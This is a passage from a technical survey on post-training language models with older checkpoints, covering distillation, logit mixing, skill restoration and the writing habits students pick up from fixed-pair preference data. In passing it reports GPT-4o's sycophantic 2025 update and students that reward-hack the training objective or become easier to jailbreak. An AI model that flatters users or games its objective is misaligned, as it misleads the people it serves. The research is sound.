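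RIDE scored best with $\lambda$ between about 1.15 and 1.35, and at 1.5 and 2 it scored below plain imitation. It also requires the student to start from the teacher's earlier checkpoint, so unlike Direct-OPD, it cannot carry a small model's improvement into a larger one.

### How distillation collapses

On-policy distillation can fail badly even without extrapolation. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, trained the base version of Qwen3 1.7B with Qwen3 4B as the teacher. By the end of training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's answers hit the limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive. The student's accuracy still rose from 0.2% to 5.4% and the training loss fell smoothly, so neither measure would have revealed the problem.

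The cause was visible before training. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's scores, the highest-scoring answers were the longest and most repetitive. One plausible reason is that once a text has started to repeat itself, further repetition is easy to predict, so a language model gives it a high probability. A model that writes well can therefore be a poor judge of another model's text. This teacher would rarely have started repeating itself, but it rewarded the student for continuing to do so.

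Ignoring answers that reached the length limit raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and therefore rarely wrote such answers, raised it to 16.4%.

Where distillation worked, it mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve. With JustRL as the teacher, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But when Cui and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers per problem and checked doubtful cases by hand, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The trained student solved 65 of the 73 problems that the original student had solved at least once.

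*RISE* (2026) reports a broader gain from a method that alternates reinforcement learning on checked answers with distillation from an extrapolated version of the same model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem within 16 attempts by 9.6 points and its average score by 6.3 points. The two findings are compatible, because a problem that the original model solves once in 500 attempts will usually look unsolvable when the model gets only 16.

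Without checked answers, each round of the RISE procedure extrapolated the model's own previous change, and the model eventually wrote text that never ended. The safe range for extrapolation also narrowed as training continued. Roe and colleagues saw similar runaway traits when they repeatedly trained a model against its initial version.

Fang and colleagues saw the opposite symptom when they removed one part of their method, SD-OPD. In the full method, the student's own shift since pretraining determines how strongly training pushes each token, but only where a separate teacher would push it in the same direction. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way with a 4-billion-parameter teacher scored 52.6, compared with 42.9 for ordinary distillation. Without the teacher's check, the student scored zero on all six mathematics tests, and every answer was between 5 and 13 tokens long.

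### Without an answer key

Nearly all the recent evidence comes from mathematics and programming. There, an answer key usually supplies the reward for the teacher's reinforcement learning, so the shift tends to point towards correct answers. The key usually also lets developers notice when they have extrapolated too far, as Yang and colleagues did at $\lambda = 1.5$. Developers rarely have anything comparable for honesty, caution or a willingness to disagree with the user.

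The shift also includes every change that training made, intended or not. Fang and colleagues compared a post-trained Qwen3 model with its base version on mathematical solutions. The average change per token was 4.1 times as large for wording and formatting as for numbers, operators and other mathematical content. Mathematics tests measure whether a student that follows such a shift gets more answers right, but not how the rest of its behaviour changes.

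The earlier work on chat models came closer to this question, but it relied mainly on other models as judges. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, where one win rate covered both, so a gain in one could hide a loss in the other. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 41 to 47 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, but they state that they did not consider safety or honesty when designing the method. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that RIDE could amplify a teacher's biases and errors beyond the teacher's level, and they say developers should test the student's safety separately.

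Extrapolation can also overshoot when a value has a right amount. If reinforcement learning raises the share of answers that admit uncertainty from 10% to 20%, and 20% is about right, then $\lambda = 2$ gives 36%, which is too high. A good habit that the student rarely shows may instead increase too little. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested only faults, but a student that almost never admits uncertainty may learn little from a teacher that often does, for the same reason that their student was slow to learn its teacher's mistake.

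Finding out would require measuring such habits at several values of $\lambda$ and on randomly sampled answers. Sampling matters because, in the list experiment, Qwen3 students made the teacher's mistake in about a fifth of their sampled answers, while their single most probable answers remained almost perfect.

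## What can an older checkpoint still teach its successor?

Extrapolation treats the whole change between two checkpoints as progress, but an old checkpoint has two other uses that don't depend on this assumption. A developer can use the old model's mistakes to find where the new model is still weak, while using a known correct answer to set the direction of training. The old model can also teach its successor a skill that the successor has lost.

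### Mixing in an old model's mistakes

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of token $k$ is $P(k) - \mathbb{1}[k=y]$, where $y$ is the correct token. Each step therefore lowers a wrong token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so training does little to reduce a plausible mistake further once it has become fairly rare.

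Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, strengthen this push with a checkpoint that still gives the mistake a high probability. Their method, WMSS, first fine-tunes a base model for one pass over the data. The base model then serves as the old checkpoint and the fine-tuned one as the new. Both process the same correct solution, and the method mixes their logits:

$$z_{\text{mix}} = \lambda z_{\text{new}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{old}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log P_{\text{mix}}(y).$$

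The main experiments use $\lambda = 0.5$. After training, the developers keep only the new model, so it takes no extra compute to run.

Suppose the next token in a calculation should be 56, the product of 7 and 8. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes each of the new model's logits.

| Token | New logit | Old logit | Mixed logit | New probability | Mixed probability | Push, SFT | Push, mixed |
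|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 95.0% | 81.3% | +0.050 | +0.093 |
| 54 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.7% | 18.1% | −0.047 | −0.091 |
| banana | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0.2% | 0.5% | −0.002 | −0.003 |

The new model receives only half the gradient of the mixed loss, because its logits make up half the mixture. Even so, the push against 54 nearly doubles, while the push against the absurd answer hardly changes. Where the two checkpoints agree completely, the push is half its usual size. The optimizer largely compensates for the overall size of the gradients, so mixing mainly shifts training towards tokens that the old checkpoint got wrong or was unsure about.

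WMSS also selects which solutions to train on. It measures each model's entropy $H$, which is zero when all the probability is on one token and grows as the probability spreads out, and averages it over the tokens of the reference solution. With $\Delta H = H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}}$, the chance of drawing an example is proportional to

$$0.1\,\max(-\Delta H, 0) + 0.8\,H_{\text{new}} + 0.1\,\max(\Delta H, 0).$$

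The first term favours examples on which the model has become more certain, the second those on which it is still uncertain, and the third those on which it has become less certain, which may be a sign of forgetting. Since the first and third weights are equal, the formula reduces to $0.8\,H_{\text{new}} + 0.1\,|\Delta H|$ and gives progress and forgetting the same weight. The old checkpoint also has little influence on the result. In a sample of training examples, the average entropy was 0.52 for the old model and 0.44 for the new one, and for an example with those values the change makes up about 2% of the weight. The rule also doesn't use the reference answer, so an example that the new model gets confidently wrong is unlikely to get extra training.

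### What WMSS gained

In the comparison, every method made two passes over the data, and WMSS used the mixed loss on the second. The table includes the best score among four alternatives, one of which was SPIN.

| Base model | Maths, SFT | Maths, best alternative | Maths, WMSS | Code, SFT | Code, best alternative | Code, WMSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 66.9 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 56.2 |
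| Qwen3 4B | 64.2 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 48.5 | 51.5 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.4 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 39.0 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.7 | 52.1 | 54.1 | 26.4 | 28.1 | 30.3 |

The gains over SFT, up to 5.9 points in mathematics and 4.4 in programming, are consistent, although each figure comes from a single run. The lead over the alternatives in mathematics is less certain because the researchers trained the two strongest alternatives for the Qwen models, SPIN and another method that generates its own training text, on only 20,000 of the 111,657 mathematics examples to save computation.

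Both parts of the method helped. On three mathematics tests, Qwen3 4B averaged 54.4 with SFT, 56.3 with the selection rule alone, 58.2 with mixing alone and 59.9 with both.

Two other experiments fit the explanation less well. The algorithm updates the old checkpoint along with the new one, although some passages in the paper's appendix describe the old one as frozen. When Chen and colleagues froze it, without the selection rule, the new model's score on MATH-500 fell from 65.8 to 63.2, compared with 68.8 when both models trained. The method also failed badly, scoring 48.4 on MATH-500, when the old checkpoint was only 18 training steps older than the new one. By the gradient argument, training with two nearly identical models should resemble ordinary fine-tuning at half strength, so the argument can't explain such a low score. The checkpoints evidently need to be some distance apart, but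 it is unclear why.

### What a correct answer protects against

Nothing in the mixed loss rewards the new model for resembling the old one. If the old checkpoint stays fixed, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and training makes the mixture match the reference solutions exactly, then the new model must satisfy

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

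This again extrapolates from the old model past the reference solutions. Where only one token is correct, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is zero for every other token, so the new model learns the correct one regardless of the old model's faults. The policy shift doesn't protect against those faults in this way, because it contains no separate record of what is correct.

Where several continuations are acceptable, the formula works like ExOPD's with the policy shift doubled, so the new model overshoots the references. This may partly explain why freezing the old checkpoint did harm. Chen and colleagues tested only tasks with one right answer, and they warn that strongly suppressing alternatives could make a model overconfident in conversation or other open-ended writing.

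The protection also depends on whether the reference answers are correct. Suppose a reference answer repeats a common misconception, which the new model has mostly learned, while the old model still gives the true answer a probability of 50%. The numbers are then the same as in the three-token example, with the true answer in place of 54, and training would suppress the true answer almost twice as hard as ordinary fine-tuning does.

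In these experiments, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reference solutions for mathematics and programming, and Qwen3 32B wrote those for logic. The researchers kept only solutions whose final answer was right or whose program passed its tests. These checks don't detect a faulty step that happens to lead to the right result, and they don't remove the habits of the model that wrote the solutions.

### Steering images away from an older model

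Image generation offers a close parallel, and there the old model's weaknesses help without any reference answer. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step a network, the denoiser, predicts what the clean image looks like. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, run a good denoiser $D_1$ and a poor one $D_0$ side by side and use

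$$D_w = D_0 + w\,(D_1 - D_0), \qquad w > 1,$$

which moves the prediction past the good model's, away from the poor one's. They call this autoguidance. It changes how the model generates images and involves no further training of the good model.

The table gives results for one model, EDM2-S. The measure, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

| Poor model | FID |
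|---|---|
| None | 2.56 |
| Smaller, fully trained | 2.13 |
| Same size, less training | 1.51 |
| Smaller, with a sixteenth of the training | 1.34 |

A less trained model of the same size gave most of the benefit, which suggests that undertraining was a more useful weakness than small size. An early checkpoint of a smaller model worked even better.

Karras and colleagues attribute the gain to errors that the two models share. A weaker version of a model should make the same errors, but larger, so the difference between the two models' outputs points away from the error. To test this, they deliberately damaged a good model. Randomly switching off 5% of its internal units, a technique called dropout, worsened its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Steering it away from a copy with 10% dropout brought the score back to 2.55. Adding different amounts of noise to the two models' inputs gave a similar result.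 But when one model had dropout and the other had noisy inputs, steering gave no improvement. Geng and colleagues found a similar condition in their analysis of simple classifiers, where a pair of teachers helped most when the worse one's errors were a larger version of the better one's.

*In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes making the poor model on the spot by running the good one with dropout. Karras and colleagues had found that artificially damaging a good model did not produce a useful guide, presumably because the model's real errors differ from the artificial ones.

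Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) later disputed the whole explanation in *Guidance as Variance Matching*. They examined Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the weaker prediction comes from the same network without the user's prompt. Guidance at the published strength made the prediction of the clean image less accurate at every step, by up to a factor of four, even though guidance generally improves the finished images. They argue that a denoiser predicts an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so its predictions vary too little, and that guidance restores the missing variation.

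On this account, a checkpoint from the same training run shares some of the later model's random errors. These cancel in $D_1 - D_0$, making the difference smaller, so $w$ has to be larger than it would be with an independently trained model. In the idealized calculation, it has to be about 1.7 times as large for a checkpoint with half of the later model's training. In experiments, the checkpoint needed a larger $w$ only if it had at least half of the training, and the increase was smaller than predicted. The result concerns how far to steer and doesn't show that checkpoints from the same run make better guides.

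Backour and colleagues took two models trained on different data and found that steering either one away from the other improved its images. So a gain from steering away from a model doesn't prove that the model is worse.

Karras and colleagues caution that if the training data change between two snapshots, the later one's errors may no longer be a milder version of the earlier one's. This applies to language models too, because post-training changes the data at every stage. The older model may then be better at whatever the latest stage left out.

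### Restoring skills that later training erased

The AI company Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. Further training on those documents damaged the assistant's ability to follow instructions, and the company repaired it by using the original model as a teacher (*On-Policy Distillation*, October 2025).

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Questions about the company | IFEval |
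|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41% | 83% |

No mixture of documents and chat data fully preserved the original IFEval score. For the repair, the damaged model answered general chat prompts, and each token it wrote earned the reward

$$\log \pi_{\text{original}}(v\mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(v\mid s),$$

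where $v$ is the token and $s$ is the text before it. This is ordinary on-policy distillation with the student's own past as the teacher. It worked without erasing the new knowledge because the prompts had nothing to do with the documents. On questions about the company, the original model would have pulled the student back towards its own ignorance.

When Thinking Machines generated the chat data to mix in with the documents, responses from the original 8-billion-parameter model preserved chat skills better than responses from the stronger 32-billion-parameter version.

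Large developers have built the same kind of repair into their pipelines. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agentic work and general conversation. Because each stage could erode earlier skills, the developers added a final stage in which the last checkpoints of preceding stages act as teachers. The prompts for each teacher come from the training data of its own stage. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage".

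NVIDIA uses an earlier checkpoint to prevent a model from losing abilities during further training. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a first round of distillation combines several specialized teachers, and a second improves chat. During the second round, the model from the end of the first serves as an anchor on reasoning and agent tasks, to keep the student close to its earlier performance. The developers had noticed that some test scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined.

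In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) compared repair and prevention in one experiment. A 1.5-billion-parameter student learned logic, mathematics, programming, safety and instruction following in that order, each from a different expert model. For repair, Qiu saved a snapshot of the student after each stage and later used it to teach that stage's subject. For prevention, Qiu included some prompts from earlier subjects in each stage, with the student from the end of the previous stage as the only teacher.

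| Training | Logic | Maths | Code | Safety | Instructions | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five stages in sequence | 42.7 | 32.7 | 61.2 | 39.3 | 36.3 | 42.9 |
| Sequence, then repair from all snapshots | 46.0 | 37.3 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 35.4 | 48.6 |
| Prevention with the previous model | 45.8 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 53.3 | 35.1 | 49.0 |

Both approaches recovered most of what the sequence had lost, but scored about a point lower on the newest skill. The difference between them was within the noise of the evaluation, even though the teacher in the second approach had already been through later stages and could have forgotten some of what it was supposed to preserve. Prevention took 174 training steps and repair took 139, but doubling the length of the repair didn't improve the result. A developer who still has all five expert models may not need an old checkpoint, since one way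 of merging the experts' parameters scored 52.3 without any training.

The large gain in safety may partly reflect a restored tendency to refuse, as well as a restored ability to recognize harmful requests, because two of the three safety tests reward refusing harmful requests and only one rewards answering harmless ones. When the average balances these two kinds of test, the gain from repair shrinks from 5.8 points to about one. The 11 tests outside safety are firmer evidence that the repair worked. Their average rose from 43.8 to 47.3, although part of the original loss on some of them was only a change in answer format that the scoring program couldn't read.

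### Age as a grade

A newer version can also be worse on a trait that nobody was measuring. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began restoring the previous version. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in standard evaluations and that users in a small trial had liked it. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

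A developer who ranked these two versions by age, test results or the trial would have labelled the flattering responses as chosen. Reversing the order would also have been wrong, because it would have marked any real improvements in the update as faults. Ranking models by size has the same weakness, since it also gives one rank to everything a model does.

The Thinking Machines figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from treating the older checkpoint as worse at a skill it does better. Suppose a developer had used the model trained on the mixture as both the chosen model and the reference, and the original as the rejected model. If we treat the IFEval scores as the share of responses that follow instructions, the formula for the ideal optimum with $\beta = 1$ implies that training would lower that share from 79% to about 71%. Using the original as a teacher on chat prompts raised it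 to 83%. The same two checkpoints can thus repair a skill or damage it further, depending on which one the developer treats as better at that skill.

Ranking checkpoints by age is more reasonable for a skill that the latest stage trained directly and that has improved in testing. For other skills, the developer has to compare the checkpoints one skill at a time and choose each teacher's prompts accordingly. This works only for traits that someone measures. Before OpenAI released the new GPT-4o, a few of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

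## Does the student learn quality or the writing habits of the models behind the data?

When a developer ranks one model above another, the training data also favors the higher-ranked model's writing habits. Suppose the larger model usually puts its final answer in bold and the smaller one usually doesn't. If the larger model writes every chosen response and the smaller one writes every rejected response, bold text predicts the label. A student can then lower its training loss by using more bold text, even if its answers get no better.

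### How well one habit predicts the label

In October 2026 Curci and colleagues worked out how much such a habit reveals. They call it a spurious feature, meaning a property that predicts which response is labelled better without making it better. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of C's and R's responses that have the habit. Now imagine a classifier that knows only whether each response has it. It guesses that the response with the habit is the chosen one, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it. If the models write independently, its accuracy is

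$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c - p_r).$$

If R has the habit more often, the classifier does better by reversing its guesses, so its accuracy in general is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|p_c - p_r|$.

Suppose a habit appears in 90% of C's responses and 30% of R's. In $0.9 \times 0.7 = 63\%$ of pairs, only the chosen response has the habit, and the classifier is right. In 3%, only the rejected response has it, and the classifier is wrong. In the other 34%, both responses have it or neither does, so the classifier guesses and gets half of them right. Its overall accuracy is therefore 80%. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this, because the same two models write all of them.

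The formula applies to wanted features too. If C is correct 70% of the time and R 50%, correctness predicts the label only 60% of the time, so bold text predicts it better. Once a student has learned the habit, it ranks most pairs as labeled, so DPO may do little more to teach it correctness.

Averaging over subjects can hide the problem. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics, where C has some habit in 90% of its responses and R in 10%, and half are about programming, where the rates are reversed. Each model then has the habit in 50% of its responses overall, so the habit predicts the label with only 50% accuracy across the whole dataset. But within each subject, it predicts the label with 90% accuracy. A language model can easily tell mathematics from programming, so it can learn a separate rule for each.

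### Fixed pairs against judged data

To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge model had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a fixed pair of models, always labelling the larger model's response as chosen. Each student trained for 1,000 steps in batches of 128 pairs. The table shows the change in each student's average score on seven tests.

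| Student | Score before | Many models, judged | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 40.2 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.4 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 36.0 | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 44.5 | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.9 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Aya 23 8B | 37.5 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

They then tried four other pairs on some of these students: Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, OLMo 2 32B over 1B, OLMo 2 7B over 1B, and Gemma 2 27B over 9B. Most did little better. The only exceptions were on Mistral 7B, where two pairs slightly outperformed the judged data, which had barely helped that student.

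The gap was widest for OLMo 2 1B after SFT, the model for which the prompts had been collected. The judged data raised its average on four tests by 4.80 points, while the five fixed pairs changed it by −0.14 on average and +0.67 at best. The two OLMo 2 pairs had a further disadvantage because the smaller model in both is the finished OLMo 2 1B, a later version of the student. Training on these pairs pushed the student away from the responses of a model that scores 67.5% on grade-school mathematics, compared with its own 51.9%.

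### Signs that students learned the habits

Length is the easiest habit to check. The chosen response was the longer one in about 82% of response pairs from the Qwen3 models and 87% of those from the Gemma models, compared with 55% in the judged data. The two OLMo 2 model pairs had almost no bias toward longer responses, at 44% and 48%. Of the five model pairs, OLMo 2 32B over 1B also gave the best average gain across the four students that trained on all five, at about 0.95 points. The judged data gave 2.5 points, so length can explain only part of the difference in gains.

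Curci and colleagues next trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to grade-school mathematics problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed results. Length was not included. They measured how often the classifier rated a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one. It did so 83% of the time for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% of the time for another pair, which they picked to show how extreme the problem can be. They gave scores for only these two pairs, so it is unclear how well formatting would distinguish chosen from rejected responses in the judged data.

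The training curves support the same conclusion. With fixed pairs, the students' implicit rewards ranked the training pairs correctly about 27% more often than with judged data, and by wider margins, but the students improved less on the tests. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, where a model gets better at the training objective without getting better at the task. This is plausible, but it assumes that the quality gap was the same in both datasets, which they did not measure. A judge's occasional mistakes would also make its labels harder to fit.

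In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained Llama 2 7B to prefer Gemma 2 9B's responses over Mistral 7B's, and it began to use more emojis and bold text, as Gemma does. They also tried SPIN's setup on grade-school mathematics, with human solutions as the chosen responses and the student's own as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The human solutions contained more digits, and the student learned to fill its answers with repetitive, meaningless calculations.

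The harm to safety can be large even when scores on general tests barely change. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six students of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts, then measured how often attackers' prompts obtained a harmful answer. Attacks succeeded 55% of the time on average when a stronger model always wrote the chosen response and the student wrote the rejected one. The rate was 22% when a reward model picked the best and worst responses from 11 models, and 14% when it picked both from the student's own responses. Similar changes to a general preference dataset hardly affected knowledge and reasoning scores.

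When GPT-4o's responses were the chosen ones, a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly, and the students' training loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps. Wang and colleagues could not identify which writing habit was responsible. In a dataset with human-chosen responses, attacks succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 49% after matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses and 60% after removing formatting debris. Writing habits may not be the whole cause, because the students had already had safety training and fixed labels mark a student's response as rejected even when it is a proper refusal.

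### More models or a better judge?

Judged data use responses from more models than a fixed pair does, and a judge chooses which response is preferred. Huang and Goyal tested the effect of the judge alone by changing only the labels. They had Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B answer the same 60,000 prompts. One dataset always labeled Gemma's response as preferred, while the other used a reward model's choices, which favored Gemma about 70% of the time. Llama 2 7B's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 8.9% to 10.6% with the reward model's labels and fell to 6.7% with the fixed ones. Llama 3.2 1B also did worse with the fixed labels on two of three chat tests, though slightly better on Arena-Hard.

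A judge helps partly because it makes the label depend less on which model wrote the response. If the judge chooses C's response in a share $q$ of the pairs, regardless of the habit, the classifier's accuracy falls to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2q-1)|p_c-p_r|$ for $q$ above one half. With $q = 0.7$, the habit in the earlier example predicts the label 62% of the time instead of 80%. The judge also corrects wrong labels, and this experiment can't separate the two benefits.

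Curci and colleagues instead used nine models, sorted into three tiers by test scores. They paired responses from different tiers and chose the one from the higher tier, without using a judge. The middle tier's responses were therefore sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. When many models write the responses, a habit may be more common on the chosen side in some pairs and on the rejected side in others, so the differences partly cancel out.

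| Student | Average fixed pair | Best fixed pair | Nine models, no judge | Many models, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For three of the four students, using nine models closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap between the average fixed pair and the judged data. The best fixed pair still beat the nine models for two students, although a developer wouldn't know in advance which pair that was. Most of the improvement came from IFEval. On the other six tests, the nine models did slightly better than the average pair for two students and worse for the other two. Even the IFEval gain may not be due to diversity. IFEval scores ranged from 16% to 77% and helped determine the tiers, so the chosen responses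 may simply have followed instructions much better than the rejected ones.

A large pool of models scored by a judge can also end up working much like a fixed pair. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a preference dataset of about 246,000 pairs, made by taking the judge's highest- and lowest-scoring responses from models of very unequal ability. On a five-point scale, 87% of the chosen responses scored at least 4.9 and 97% of the rejected ones scored below 2. If the same strong models nearly always supply the chosen response and the same weak ones the rejected response, their habits will again predict the label. Curci and colleagues' result that pools avoid this bias holds only if the habit is unrelated to quality, which is not the case if, for example, better models generally write longer answers.

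### Why did fixed pairs work elsewhere?

These results seem to contradict those of Geng and colleagues, whose best fixed pair matched judged data for two students. The closest comparison is between two sizes of OLMo 2 after SFT, on tests of instruction following, common misconceptions and two levels of mathematics. Geng and colleagues' fixed pair raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on these tests by 6.1 points, and judged data raised it by 7.0. For Curci and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, a fixed pair lowered the average by 0.1 points and judged data raised it by 4.8.

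So the choice of tests can't explain the disagreement. Unsuitable prompts probably don't explain it either, since both teams used prompts from OLMo 2's own preference data. Student size may contribute, but in Curci and colleagues' experiments, students with 7 and 8 billion parameters did no better with fixed pairs than smaller ones.

Tuning probably explains some of the losses. Curci and colleagues found that training on fixed pairs often worked best at the lowest learning rate they tried. They later tested rates ten times lower, but not for the six students in the first table. They also trained for a fixed number of steps, whereas Geng and colleagues varied the amount of data and kept the best of five random seeds. Ettinger and colleagues found that early stopping was important for DPO when training Olmo 3. But a lower rate or a shorter run mainly protects a student from damage, and it is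 less clear how either would produce the five points that OLMo 2 1B failed to gain.

The source models are a more promising explanation, because their habits differ. When Geng and colleagues paired Qwen 2.5 3B with the 1.5B version, the rejected responses were longer on average (777 tokens against 709), possibly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Learning to avoid such repetition is harmless. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that were cut off, and the chosen response was usually the longer one in their Qwen3 pairs.

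Some writing habits may help the student. In some of Geng and colleagues' pairs, the larger model wrote out its reasoning while the smaller one gave only the answer. A classifier could use that difference to tell which model wrote a response, but a student that learns to write out its reasoning may well get more problems right. Relabelling these pairs with GPT-4o should have weakened any harmful habits, yet it didn't raise the student's average score.

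The same two source models can also give different results depending on the set-up. Training on Qwen3 32B's responses as preferred over Qwen3 0.6B's improved Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by 2.6 points, but four of Curci and colleagues' students gained only 0.1 points on average from that pair. The Olmo 3 developers had both source models reason at length before answering, while Curci and colleagues turned this reasoning off.

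Training the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models on both teams' source pairs, with the same prompts and equal tuning, would show whether the difference comes from the student or the source pair. A second experiment could test the mechanism by having one model rewrite both responses in every pair in the same style, without changing what they say. If fixed pairs then worked as well as judged data, the writing habits caused the earlier gap. Curci and colleagues consider it impractical to remove habits from a large, varied dataset, because the habits differ between subjects. It should be feasible for mathematics alone, where they have already listed the main formatting features.

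### Measuring the quality gap against all the differences

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap in ability between two models from the gap in quality within a single pair of responses.

Two pairs from the same two models can differ greatly in the second respect, so a developer can keep only the good pairs.

The simplest filter limits the difference in length between the two responses in a pair. In the data for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, a fifth of the judged pairs had length gaps of more than 538 tokens, and a fifth of the size-ranked pairs had gaps of more than 564. Ettinger and colleagues therefore limited the gap to 100 tokens for chat and multi-turn conversations. The limit lowered scores after DPO but produced a better model after reinforcement learning.

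Huang and Goyal proposed a more general measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin or DCRM:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward-model score minus the rejected one's. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The measure is high when two responses differ clearly in quality but little in anything else. With equal reward margins, a pair whose distances add up to 149 scores three times as high as one whose distances add up to 449.

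In their data, pairs from a single model, ranked by the reward model, had higher DCRM than pairs from two models, and pairs with fixed labels had the lowest. Across training sets, average DCRM correlated with the student's gain on AlpacaEval at 0.59. The reward margin alone correlated at 0.43 and the log-probability difference alone at −0.55, so the combined measure was only slightly better than its best component. DCRM's correlation with the student's gain was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench.

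Huang and Goyal also used DCRM to choose pairs. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each wrote several responses to every prompt, and the researchers paired one response from each model, keeping the pair with the highest DCRM. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Student | Before | One response from each model | Largest reward margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.6 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
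| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.2 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 24.5 |

Taking distance into account added 0.6 and 2.8 points to the results from the reward margin alone. Distance did not help by itself. When the researchers chose the most similar pairs of Llama 2's own responses and ignored the size of the reward margin, the model's win rate was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full measure. DCRM therefore needs a reward model to score every response, which removes much of the saving that made fixed pairs attractive.

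## Do unwanted values travel with the gains?

Length and formatting are visible in a response, but two models can also differ in ways that the training prompts never bring out, such as how they react when a user insists on a wrong answer. Reading the pairs won't reveal such a difference, so a developer has to test whether the student has picked it up.

### Truthfulness rose and resistance to jailbreaks fell

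The first results for weak pairs were partly encouraging. In Geng and colleagues' main experiment, all three weak pairs raised the Tülu 3 student's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The student scored higher each time than the better of its two teachers.

The students also took six safety tests. Three measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and three measure whether it withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. The table shows the average score on the three jailbreak tests, where higher is safer.

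| Pair | TruthfulQA, better teacher | TruthfulQA, student (46.8 before) | Jailbreak tests, chosen model | Jailbreak tests, rejected model | Jailbreak tests, student (90.1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 50.6 | 54.2 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 46.5 | 52.1 | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.2 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
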